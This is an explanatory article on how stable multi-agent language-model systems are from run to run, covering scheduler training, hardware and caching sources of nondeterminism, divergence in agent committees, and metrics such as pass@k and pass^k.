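# Run-to-run stability of multi-agent language-model systems: how it is measured and whether a scheduler can be trained for it

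## What a multi-agent system does in one run, and what it means for it to be stable

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment partly at random. A multi-agent language-model system makes several calls to such models to answer one question. The calls have different roles, instructions or tools, and they pass work to one another. Developers build these systems for jobs that are too large for a single call, such as research across many web pages. The same system can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, even though nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the agents behind the research feature in the company's Claude assistant as "non-deterministic between runs, even with identical prompts".

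### One run, from question to answer

A small multi-agent system might have four parts. A searcher looks things up, a solver works out an answer, a checker tests that answer against the evidence, and a *scheduler* decides which of them acts next and when to stop. Suppose someone asks how many years passed between the opening of the Suez Canal and the opening of the Panama Canal. That question, exactly as typed, is the *query*. The scheduler sends it to the searcher, which returns 1869 and 1914. The solver receives the dates, subtracts, and gets 45. The checker receives the dates and the answer and finds no fault, so the scheduler stops and returns 45. The sequence from query to final answer is one *run*.

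A second run of the same query can go differently. The searcher might open a different page and return 1904 for Panama, the year the United States took over construction. The solver then calculates 35. Whether the user sees that number depends on whether the scheduler calls the checker before stopping and whether the checker catches the error.

The *plan* is the set and order of calls that the scheduler chooses for one run, which here is searcher, solver, checker, stop. Some schedulers draw up the plan in advance, and others choose each call after seeing the last result. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its scheduler sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks (some of which have to wait for others), hands each subtask to an agent, and looks at the results before starting another round or giving a final answer. In Liu and Xiong's *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*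 (2026), the scheduler chooses one call at a time. At each step it either stops or picks an agent and the earlier outputs that agent may read. The choice of outputs matters because a checker that sees only "45" can do much less than one that sees both dates.

Many papers call the scheduler an orchestrator, a coordinator or a router. In Anthropic's research feature it is a "lead agent", which plans the work, starts several searchers in parallel and decides from their findings whether more research is needed. The coordinator in *TRINITY* (2025) closely resembles the one in the canal example. At every turn it picks a language model and gives it the role of thinker, worker or verifier, and the run ends when a verifier accepts the solution.

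### How a scheduler learns

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in each situation. For instance, after the solver produces an answer, a policy might call the checker 80% of the time, go back to the searcher 15% of the time and stop 5% of the time. Developers can train a policy or shape it by writing instructions for the model that acts as scheduler.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. The scheduler handles many practice queries, drawing actions at random according to its current probabilities. Each run receives a score, the *reward*, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions from better-scored runs more likely and actions from worse-scored runs less likely, then repeats the process. Nobody has to label individual calls as good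 or bad. If runs that include the checker end in right answers more often than runs that skip it, the probability of calling the checker gradually rises. Liu and Xiong train only the scheduler this way and leave the other agents unchanged. They also subtract a penalty for every call, so an extra check is worthwhile only if it improves the score by more than the penalty. GRPO, a widely used variant, grades each run against other runs of the same query.

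Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides the scheduler's job into five decisions: when to bring in another agent, which agent to give the work to, how agents communicate, how to combine what they return, and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit method for training the stopping decision by reinforcement learning in a pool of 84 works that ran to May 2026. Liu and Xiong's method, from November, covers that decision because stopping is one of the actions their scheduler learns to choose.

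### Stability and its neighbours

*Stability* is how little the result changes when the same system runs again on the same query, with identical wording, models, settings and tools. Much of the literature calls this consistency. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) define consistency as the stability of the output over repetitions of one task.

"Result" also needs a definition, because a system can reach the same final answer by different steps in different runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that single agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order from run to run but gave those tools noticeably different inputs. In the canal system, this would mean that the searcher always goes first but rarely uses the same search terms twice.

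*Accuracy* is how often the answer is right. A canal system that returns 35 on every run is perfectly stable but always wrong. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) lists stability and accuracy as separate evaluation criteria, alongside cost, latency and security.

A test that records only right or wrong can miss instability. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from a clinical benchmark five times each, with every input held fixed. Agents in this benchmark write medical orders, such as a referral or a request for medication. With the larger of two models and random sampling, the agent wrote at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed somewhere across the five runs. Yet in 22 of those tasks the benchmark marked all five runs as fails, so the score showed no variation.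 Both models were small (under ten billion parameters, and compressed to fit on a single consumer graphics card), and each worked alone, not in a team. The researchers claim only that such divergence exists and that the score can miss it, not that their rates hold for other systems.

*Robustness* concerns changed inputs. Suppose the user asks instead, "What is the gap in years between the Suez and Panama canal openings?" A system that always answers 45 to the original wording and 35 to this one is stable on both but not robust. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured stability and robustness separately in 15 models. Most handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but sensitivity to rephrasing varied widely between models.

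*Training stability* is a property of the learning process, and it does not establish whether the finished team gives the same answer twice. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which has "Stable Reinforcement Learning" in its subtitle, deals with sudden spikes in the size of the training updates. In a team, some agents act more often than others, and the runs in which they act may tend to score higher or lower. If the training procedure compares every agent with one shared average, some agents can get oversized updates that disrupt learning. *Dr. MAS* compares each agent with its own average instead, which removed most of the spikes and raised accuracy in mathematics and search tasks.

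Accuracy and stability combine in four ways, and the table shows each as ten runs of the canal query. The last column gives a rough idea of how common each case is, based on *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026). That study, again of single agents, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require looking up and combining facts. Mehta counts a task as stable if the ten runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and as unstable if they took four or more, regardless of their answers. A task counts as accurate if the most common answer was right.

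| Combination | Ten runs of the canal query | Share of tasks, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and accurate | 45 every time | 25–68% |
| Stable and inaccurate | 35 every time | 5.5–10% |
| Unstable but mostly accurate | 45 seven times, other numbers three times | 8–38% |
| Unstable and inaccurate | 45 twice, 35 four times, other numbers four times | 6–19% |

The stable and inaccurate row is the worst, because running the system again does not reveal the error. This row also holds a larger share of the errors made by models that vary less. It held 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most stable of the four models, and 25% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, the least stable. Mehta attributes about 30% of the stable wrong answers on the hardest questions to a grader that rejected correct answers because of their spelling or form.

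Stability deserves its own measure because equally accurate systems can behave very differently from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system that is always right is automatically stable in its answers, but they point out that current systems are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Suppose two systems each get 60% of their answers right on a hundred queries. The first is right on the same sixty queries every time, while the second gets every query right in six runs out of ten. The first system's developer can find the forty bad queries and either repair what causes them or send them to a person, but the second system's developer has no fixed set of bad queries to work from.

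### Repeats of one query, and queries the system has not met

To assess a system's stability, we need to know how much its results vary when a single query is repeated, and whether the stability measured on some queries carries over to *unseen queries*, meaning queries that played no part in building or training the system. Ten runs of the canal query are good evidence of how stable the system is on that query, but almost no evidence of how stable it is on a question about medieval treaties, where the searcher may find five sources that contradict one another.

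An average over many queries does not show whether repeated runs of the same query agree, because changes in opposite directions cancel. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports running a multi-agent system through a database benchmark three times with each of three models. The overall pass rate varied little, with standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, but outcomes differed between runs on 21 or 22 tasks with two of the models and on 7 with the third. One pass through the benchmark may therefore be enough for someone who cares about the average, but not for someone who needs to know how reliably the system handles a particular query.

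There is less evidence on unseen queries, and all of it comes from single agents. Mehta repeated the experiment on 50 software-repair tasks, which have little in common with looking up facts, and the four models ranked in the same order of consistency. This is encouraging but modest evidence, since chance alone would reproduce the order one time in 24. The same ranking also doesn't mean that the models were as consistent on one kind of task as on the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, a score that includes consistency, improved moderately over two years of model releases on customer-service tasks and barely at all on general-assistant tasks. A figure from one kind of query seems to be a poor guide to another kind.

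### When variation does harm and when it helps

Variation does the most harm when a system decides similar cases repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five and denies the identical request in the other two. Treating customers in the same position differently may create a legal problem for the airline as well as anger customers. Erratic suggestions are mostly a nuisance if a member of staff reviews each one before it takes effect, but without that review they become the airline's decisions. An auditor also cannot simply replay a case to learn how the system decided it, because the replay may take another path.

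Variation also makes it harder to compare two versions of a system. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of software-repair agents and found that the score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. If a developer tests a new scheduler once and sees a gain of two or three points, the gain may be due to chance.

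In other settings, people want the variation. A brainstorming tool isn't useful if it is so stable that it produces the same ideas every time. Several attempts at a problem can also beat one, provided they differ. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of its tasks on the first try, on average, and 52.9% in at least one of five tries. It solved only 15.5% in all five (written as pass^5). Which of these numbers matters depends on whether something can identify a successful attempt. Tests can do this for software, and the checker might be able to do it for the canal system. Taking the most common answer is a weak substitute, at least for agents that work in several steps. In Mehta's experiment, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points.

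Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing runs that went differently. If the scheduler always makes the same choice in a given situation, training cannot show whether another choice would have scored better. Rabanser and colleagues likewise worry that training for consistency may reduce the exploration a system needs to discover new strategies.

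## Where the variation comes from and how it grows as agents read one another

Some of the variation between runs is there on purpose. At each step a language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

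$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where the setting $T$ is the *temperature*. A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share. With only two candidates, scored 2.0 and 1.9, the first wins about 52% of draws at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the top token, which is *greedy decoding*.

The draws come from a random-number generator, which repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the *seed*. In practice, neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to 0 is enough to make runs repeatable, and some recent models don't let developers set the temperature to 0 at all. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to calling that Anthropic model, a request with any non-default temperature returns an error. Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting, according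 to OpenRouter's *Sonnet 5*.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order can change from one run to the next.

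Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the variation comes mainly from changes in the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The usual explanation is that a graphics chip works on many sums in parallel and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company's engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got the same bits each time.

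*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose the chip has to add a, b, c and d for one request. If that request is alone, the chip splits the sum between two processors to keep both busy, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive at the same time, each processor has whole sums to work on, and the calculation becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals may differ in their last digits. Users can't see or control who else is on the server, so the difference looks random to them.

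Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers switched to arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

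### Cached work and compressed weights

Servers also reuse work between requests. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at each step with a little added at the end. The server keeps its intermediate results for the opening part, the *prefix*, and calculates only what is new. This reuse affects the answer, although it shouldn't. The chip probably handles a different number of tokens at once and so adds numbers in a different order.

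*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each. The researchers ruled out batching by sending one request at a time, and they used temperature 0 and a fixed seed. Repeated runs often differed when prefix caching was on, but when it was off they matched in every token across all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program.

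The study measures two kinds of divergence. *Path divergence* is the share of tasks in which a run that uses the cache differs from a run that recalculates everything. *Run-to-run divergence* is the share in which two runs that use the cache differ from each other, which is closer to what a user would experience as instability.

Path divergence depends heavily on *quantization*, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, paths diverged on 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with four-bit weights. These figures come from running the tasks in ten random orders, and they varied little between orders. An earlier measurement gave 36.2% and 75.0%, but it is less reliable because it used a single task order, and the contents of a server's cache depend on what the server did earlier.

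When the weights went from 16-bit to three-bit, the share of near-ties between tokens grew only about 1.2-fold, while the disturbance from the cache grew 4.9-fold. The researchers also expanded the four-bit weights back into 16-bit format, which kept the rounded values but ran them through the 16-bit arithmetic routines. Path divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The extra divergence therefore comes mainly from the routines that llama.cpp, the serving program in these tests, uses for quantized weights. Other serving programs may not have this problem.

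Run-to-run divergence had a more easily removed cause, llama.cpp's second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default. With four-bit weights, the answers to 31 of the 80 tasks changed on a repeat run when this cache was on, and 1 of 80 changed when it was off. Five other task orders, all with the cache on, gave rates between 20.0% and 28.7%. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, cached answers repeated exactly. Nothing in this setup is therefore truly random, and the answer depends on the server's history as well as on the request.

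A single changed token is enough to make a task count as divergent, so the percentages look worse than they are. The models solved too few of the tool tasks to compare outcomes, so the researchers used school mathematics instead. In 1,300 comparisons, using the cache changed 13 answers from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

### Different servers and changing tool results

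A developer who uses a model through a company's interface has even less control, because two calls may reach machines with different chips or software. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only "mostly" identical outputs, and only if the seed, the settings and a *system fingerprint* all match. The fingerprint identifies the combination of weights and infrastructure that produced an answer, so a different fingerprint means that something on the server side has changed. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

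In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions from appeal cases with split decisions to three leading models of 2024, asking each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in the weight they gave the same arguments. Because the models are proprietary, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list possible causes, such as different servers behind one interface. The percentages describe older models, but they show that nominally identical calls can produce conflicting verdicts when the question is close.

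Tools add variation that has nothing to do with language models. A search engine reorders its results, a web page changes, or a database times out on one run and responds on the next. Any of these could lead the searcher in the canal example to return 1904 instead of 1914. Careful arithmetic can't prevent this variation, but saving and replaying the tool results can. Replaying works for a test but defeats the purpose of a system meant to look up current facts.

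### How far servers can remove the variation

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to make answers repeatable, but both are off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that also covers random sampling, so that the same seed should always produce the same response, while different seeds produce different ones.

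Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch, the way the server cuts up a long prompt, the contents of the cache, and whether the model was generating a text or rereading it as part of a prompt, and checked whether the logits matched bit for bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed them all with one set of attention routines, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and rereading. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed some comparisons of every kind. Developers therefore can't assume that a deterministic mode works for every model, although a mismatch in the logits doesn't always change a token, and Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models. Qin and colleagues also built their own serving program, with computer-checked proofs of its determinism, and it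 passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

These modes are slower. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% from routines that fix the order of addition. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slow routines, which cut throughput by 56% in one example. Zhao and colleagues use a faster method that processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to one fixed size, which makes the order of addition the same every time without the slow routines. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with the fixed-order routines.

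A developer can make a multi-agent system repeat itself exactly by hosting the models, choosing a serving mode that works for them, fixing the seeds and replaying tool results. The system would then be stable but not necessarily robust, since an extra comma in the query could still change the answer.

### How one changed token spreads

Suppose the searcher in the canal system is writing a search phrase, "opened" and "completed" have almost equal scores, and a rounding difference decides which one it writes. The searcher continues from that word, so the rest of the phrase may change too, and the search engine returns a different page. The searcher's summary of that page goes into the *transcript*, the shared record that the other agents read. This changes the solver's input, which shifts its scores by far more than a rounding error, enough to change choices that weren't close. The solver's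 answer is added to the transcript, and the scheduler reads it before choosing the next call. After a few steps, two runs that differed at first only by rounding may have little text in common.

A difference between runs does not always grow. Both phrases may lead to the same page, the solver may ignore the difference, or the checker may correct it.

Longer tasks can diverge more often simply because they contain more requests, even if differences don't grow from one request to the next. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that, with 16-bit weights, caching changed 3.5% of single-request mathematics answers but 37.4% of the ten-request tool tasks, and it suggests that a changed token propagates through the later requests. But a task counts as divergent at its first changed token, so later propagation can't raise the figure. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing,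 about 30% of tasks would diverge. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of task differ in other ways, but most of the gap may come from the larger number of requests.

### Five agents, twenty rounds

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, measured how differences develop over a discussion. A committee of five agents debated a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. In each round every agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's positions and the last 15 arguments. It then wrote an argument of its own and divided its preference among the options in shares that add up to 1. The average of the five agents' shares is the committee's position, $\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(i)}$, in round $t$ of run $i$. With $R$ runs, the divergence in round $t$ is the average distance between all pairs of runs:

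$$D(t)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(i)}-\bar{\mathbf p}_t^{(j)}\right\|_2 .$$

If one run is at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another is at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance between them is about 0.14. Shimao and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of $D(t)$ over rounds 3 to 20. The slope, $\hat\lambda$, is a growth rate. On the fitted line, divergence is multiplied by $e^{\hat\lambda}$ each round, so a positive slope means the runs are moving apart.

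One set of experiments eliminated run-to-run variation by running the committee with a small Qwen model, a single GPU, greedy decoding and fixed seeds. Exact repeats produced identical records. The researchers then varied only the scenario's presentation, using 20 versions (the original, ten rephrasings and nine formatting changes) that they screened by hand to keep the facts and options the same. The committee's positions moved apart over the rounds in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. This is strictly a failure of robustness rather than stability, but it is relevant to stability because it shows that discussion can make a small difference grow, whatever its source.

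The researchers also had each agent give one independent judgment, with no discussion. Recommendations then often varied less across the 20 wordings, particularly in some of the scenarios where the full committee had varied most. Because this setup removes both the repeated rounds and the reading of other agents' arguments, the comparison can't show which of them is responsible for the difference.

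The other set of experiments used commercial models through their ordinary interfaces, at temperature 0 with the same prompt every time. Here $D(t)$ does measure stability. In a health-policy scenario, the researchers varied whether the agents had roles (chair, welfare, rights, equity and security) and whether all five agents used GPT-4.1-mini or each used a different model. The table gives the growth rate for each kind of committee, from about 20 runs. The figure in brackets is the factor by which the fitted $D(t)$ grows from round 3 to round 20.

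| | All GPT-4.1-mini | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.0221 (×1.5) | 0.0947 (×5.0) |
| Roles | 0.0541 (×2.5) | 0.0519 (×2.4) |

Giving agents roles made divergence grow faster when they shared a model and slower when they used different models, so more diversity does not always mean more divergence. Across the 12 scenarios, divergence usually grew slowest in the single-model committee without roles. The effect of mixing models is hard to interpret because the mixed committee included four models that the single-model committee lacked, and any of them might have varied more on its own.

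In the health scenario, removing the chair, whose job is to draw the discussion together, reduced the growth rate more than removing any other role. The effect had the same direction in all five scenarios the researchers tried, although it was clear mainly in two. One plausible reason is that a change in the chair's synthesis can influence the whole committee at once.

The most direct evidence that reading one another's arguments matters came from experiments that shortened the agents' memory. When the researchers let agents see only the last three arguments instead of the last 15 (three full rounds), the growth rate fell in all four scenarios tested. Cutting the memory to one argument also lowered the rate in both scenarios where they tried it.

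Even so, the commercial runs are weaker evidence of amplification than they appear to be. New noise can enter at every call, so differences can accumulate even if the discussion doesn't amplify them. In a random walk, the typical distance between two walkers grows as the square root of the number of steps. Fitting the same kind of line to a square-root curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives a slope of about 0.05, close to the value for both committees with roles. Shimao and colleagues acknowledge that these runs provide less evidence about how small differences grow than the deterministic runs, where no new noise can enter.

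### What happens at a near-tie

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where runs can start to differ. They gave a health-financing question to a similar committee, again using a small Qwen model and greedy decoding. Their indicator of vulnerability is the *margin*, the gap between the logits of the top two tokens.

They first had to rule out ordinary noise. For each call they studied, they rebuilt the exact input, generated the response again without changing anything, and compared the two responses token by token. They continued only if the responses matched, as happened in all 1,280 checks of the main experiment.

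Partway through a response, just before the model scored the next token, the researchers added a displacement to its *residual state*, the list of numbers that carries intermediate results from layer to layer. They did this at positions where the margin was small and, as a control, at positions where it was large. The displacements ranged from 0.1% to 100% of the state's size. The model then continued without further intervention, and the researchers checked whether any of the next ten tokens had changed.

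The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin positions and in none of 2,560 at high-margin positions. The two largest displacements, which were far larger than rounding errors, produced most of the changes. Without them, the text still changed in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and in no high-margin ones. Displacements chosen to narrow the margin changed the text in 43.3% of trials, compared with 2.5% for equally large displacements chosen to widen it.

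Shimao and Khern-am-nuai don't present their displacements as a model of real noise, but ordinary caching produces the same pattern. In the four-bit runs of *Same Request, Different Answer*, the token changed at 19 of 42 positions with a margin below 0.1, at 4 of 629 with a margin between 1 and 3, and at none of 8,038 with a margin above 3.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai tested how a changed token affects the decision by inserting 15 altered responses from low-margin positions into the shared transcript and letting the committee continue to round 20. The text stayed different in all 15 cases. The committee's preferences or decision later changed in four of them, and three ended in a different final decision. In 16 control runs without an altered response, everything downstream repeated exactly.

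Three of the 15 altered responses changed the committee's decision. The researchers selected the 15 cases, so this fraction doesn't estimate how often a changed token alters a decision. They also didn't test a single agent for comparison, so we don't know whether a committee amplifies a changed token more than one agent does when it rereads its own text.

### Whether to call it chaos

An earlier version of the committee study had the title *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*. The current title drops the word, and Shimao and colleagues now state that they do not claim a mathematical proof of chaos. That is the right call. The growth rate $\hat\lambda$ imitates the Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast neighbouring paths separate in a dynamical system. If two paths start a distance $\delta_0$ apart and are $\delta(t)$ apart at time $t$, the exponent is

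$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

Neither limit can be reached here. Two different texts differ by at least one character, so the starting difference can't shrink towards zero, and the discussion lasts only 20 rounds. At the lowest rate in the table, divergence would take about 31 rounds to double, longer than the whole discussion. A positive slope doesn't establish exponential growth either, because linear growth also produces one.

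A system with a bounded state can still be chaotic, as Lorenz's model of convection is, but the bounds limit how long exponential growth can last. Preference shares lie between 0 and 1, so for 20 runs $D(t)$ can never exceed about 0.99, which it would reach if every committee were unanimous and the runs split about evenly among three options. Starting from 0.1, the fastest growth in the table would reach that limit after 24 rounds. A deterministic committee with limited memory also has only finitely many possible states, so it would eventually start repeating itself, which a chaotic path never does.

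"Sensitive dependence on the starting text" is a fair description of the deterministic experiments. The commercial runs don't establish even that, so "run-to-run divergence" is an adequate term for them.

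## Measuring how often repeated runs succeed

The simplest way to record stability is to run one query $n$ times and count the number of correct runs, $c$. If the canal system gives the correct answer, 45, in seven out of ten runs, then $n=10$ and $c=7$. The *success rate* $p$ is the probability that a new run of that query succeeds, and $c/n$ is the usual estimate of it.

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the result from run to run is $p(1-p)$. This *within-query variance* is 0 when the query always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the query succeeds half the time.

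A handful of runs gives only a loose estimate of $p$. A query with a success rate of 69% has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in eight runs out of eight, so a perfect record over that many runs doesn't establish perfect stability.

### The spread of the total score

A benchmark score is the share of queries that a system gets right in one pass. Suppose there are $N$ queries with success rates $p_1,\dots,p_N$, and the runs don't influence one another. The standard deviation of the score from pass to pass is then

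$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Two hypothetical systems are each run repeatedly on the same ten queries. System A solves each query independently with probability 0.8, while system B always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Both average 80%, but B scores exactly 80% on every run, while A's score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10\times0.16}/10$, or about 12.6 percentage points, so runs at 70% or 90% are not unusual.

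This measure shrinks as the benchmark grows, even if each query is just as unstable. With 1,000 queries instead of ten, A's standard deviation would be only 1.3 points, although each query would still fail one run in five. This is how the total for the database benchmark in the first section could stay steady while about twenty of its tasks kept changing outcome.

The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from a few runs. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, ran most models eight times on business tasks such as querying a database. With $R$ runs, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(R-1)}$. This is 27% for eight runs and 50% for three, so a small difference in spread between two systems is weak evidence that one is more stable.

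### pass@k and pass^k

*pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a single query with a known success rate,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k.$$

Researchers compute the value for each query and average it over the benchmark. At $k=5$, system A has a pass@5 of almost 1.00 and a pass^5 of 0.33. System B has 0.80 for both, because repeating a query never changes its outcome.

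The difference between the two numbers is the probability that $k$ runs include both successes and failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the single-prompt reliability gap. It is 0.67 for A and 0 for B. For the software-repair agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the gap over five runs was 37 percentage points.

In practice nobody knows $p$. The standard estimators use the counts directly:

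$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, and it is 0 when $k$ is larger than $n$. Seven of the canal system's ten runs succeeded. The ten runs contain 252 different groups of five, and 21 of those groups contain only successful runs, so the estimate of pass^5 is 21/252, or 0.083.

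Calculating $0.7^5$ instead gives 0.168, about twice the counting method's estimate, and this approach overestimates $p^5$ on average. The counting method is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates average out to $p^5$. This is because any five of the ten runs are a fair sample of five runs, so the chance that all five succeed is exactly $p^5$, and averaging over the 252 groups doesn't change that expected value. A single estimate can still be far off. When $k=n$, the estimate for one query can only be 0 or 1, so a pass^8 figure from eight runs is the share of queries for which all eight runs succeeded.

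A second, worse shortcut is to calculate pass^5 from the overall score alone. For a system that scores 80%, this gives $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, which is right for A but too low for B. Whenever success rates differ between queries, the true figure is higher, sometimes many times higher.

The estimators also assume that attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. This means that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of another. Rupawalla (2026) states in *Bank-World* that pass^k is the probability that $k$ fresh attempts all succeed only if this assumption holds.

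The causes of variation described in the previous section can break both conditions. Ten runs on one afternoon may all get the same search results, while ten runs spread over a month would not. If the system does well on some days and badly on others, runs from a single day will tend to succeed or fail together, and pass^k will on average be higher than for runs on separate days. The extreme case is a fixed seed on a deterministic server, where ten identical runs give no more information than one. If a provider updates its model halfway through the test, the later runs may have a different chance of success, in which case the runs are no longer identically distributed.

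The right $k$ depends on the job. ThinkingBox, the Microsoft benchmark that Kundu (2026) presents in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, tests whether an agent can do a task twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds on 95% of runs would succeed on all twenty 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 99% of runs would do so 82% of the time.

### Taking accuracy out of the measure

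pass^k rewards stability, but it rewards accuracy too. Add two more systems to the example. System C always solves three of the ten queries and never solves the rest. System D solves every query with probability 0.95.

| System | Average score | SD of score | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every query at 0.8 | 80% | 12.6 points | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| B: eight always, two never | 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
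| C: three always, seven never | 30% | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| D: every query at 0.95 | 95% | 6.9 points | 0.77 | 0.81 |

C never varies, yet its pass^5 is lower than A's. A low pass^5 could therefore mean that a system is inconsistent or that it is bad at the task.

Rabanser and colleagues try to separate the two with *outcome consistency*, the last column of the table. For $T$ tasks with observed success rates $\hat p_t$, the current version of their measure is

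$$C_{\text{out}}=1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t).$$

Multiplying by 4 is the same as dividing each task's variance by 0.25, the largest variance a right-or-wrong result can have. A task that always fails counts as fully consistent, just like one that always succeeds, so B and C both score 1. A's true success rate is 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.16, so it scores $1-4\times0.16=0.36$.

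This fixes the problem with C, but accuracy still affects the score. D scores much higher than A because it fails less often, even though both spread their failures evenly over every query.

The study's appendix describes a slightly different measure, a variance normalized by the maximum possible "at a given accuracy level". This can't work for individual tasks, because a task's success rate $p$ fixes its variance at $p(1-p)$, and dividing that by itself always gives 1. The February 2026 preprint used a formula of this kind, dividing the sample variance by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. With five runs, that gives every task with a mixed record a score of −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Rabanser and colleagues have since thanked four readers for spotting a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation, and the current version uses the fixed maximum.

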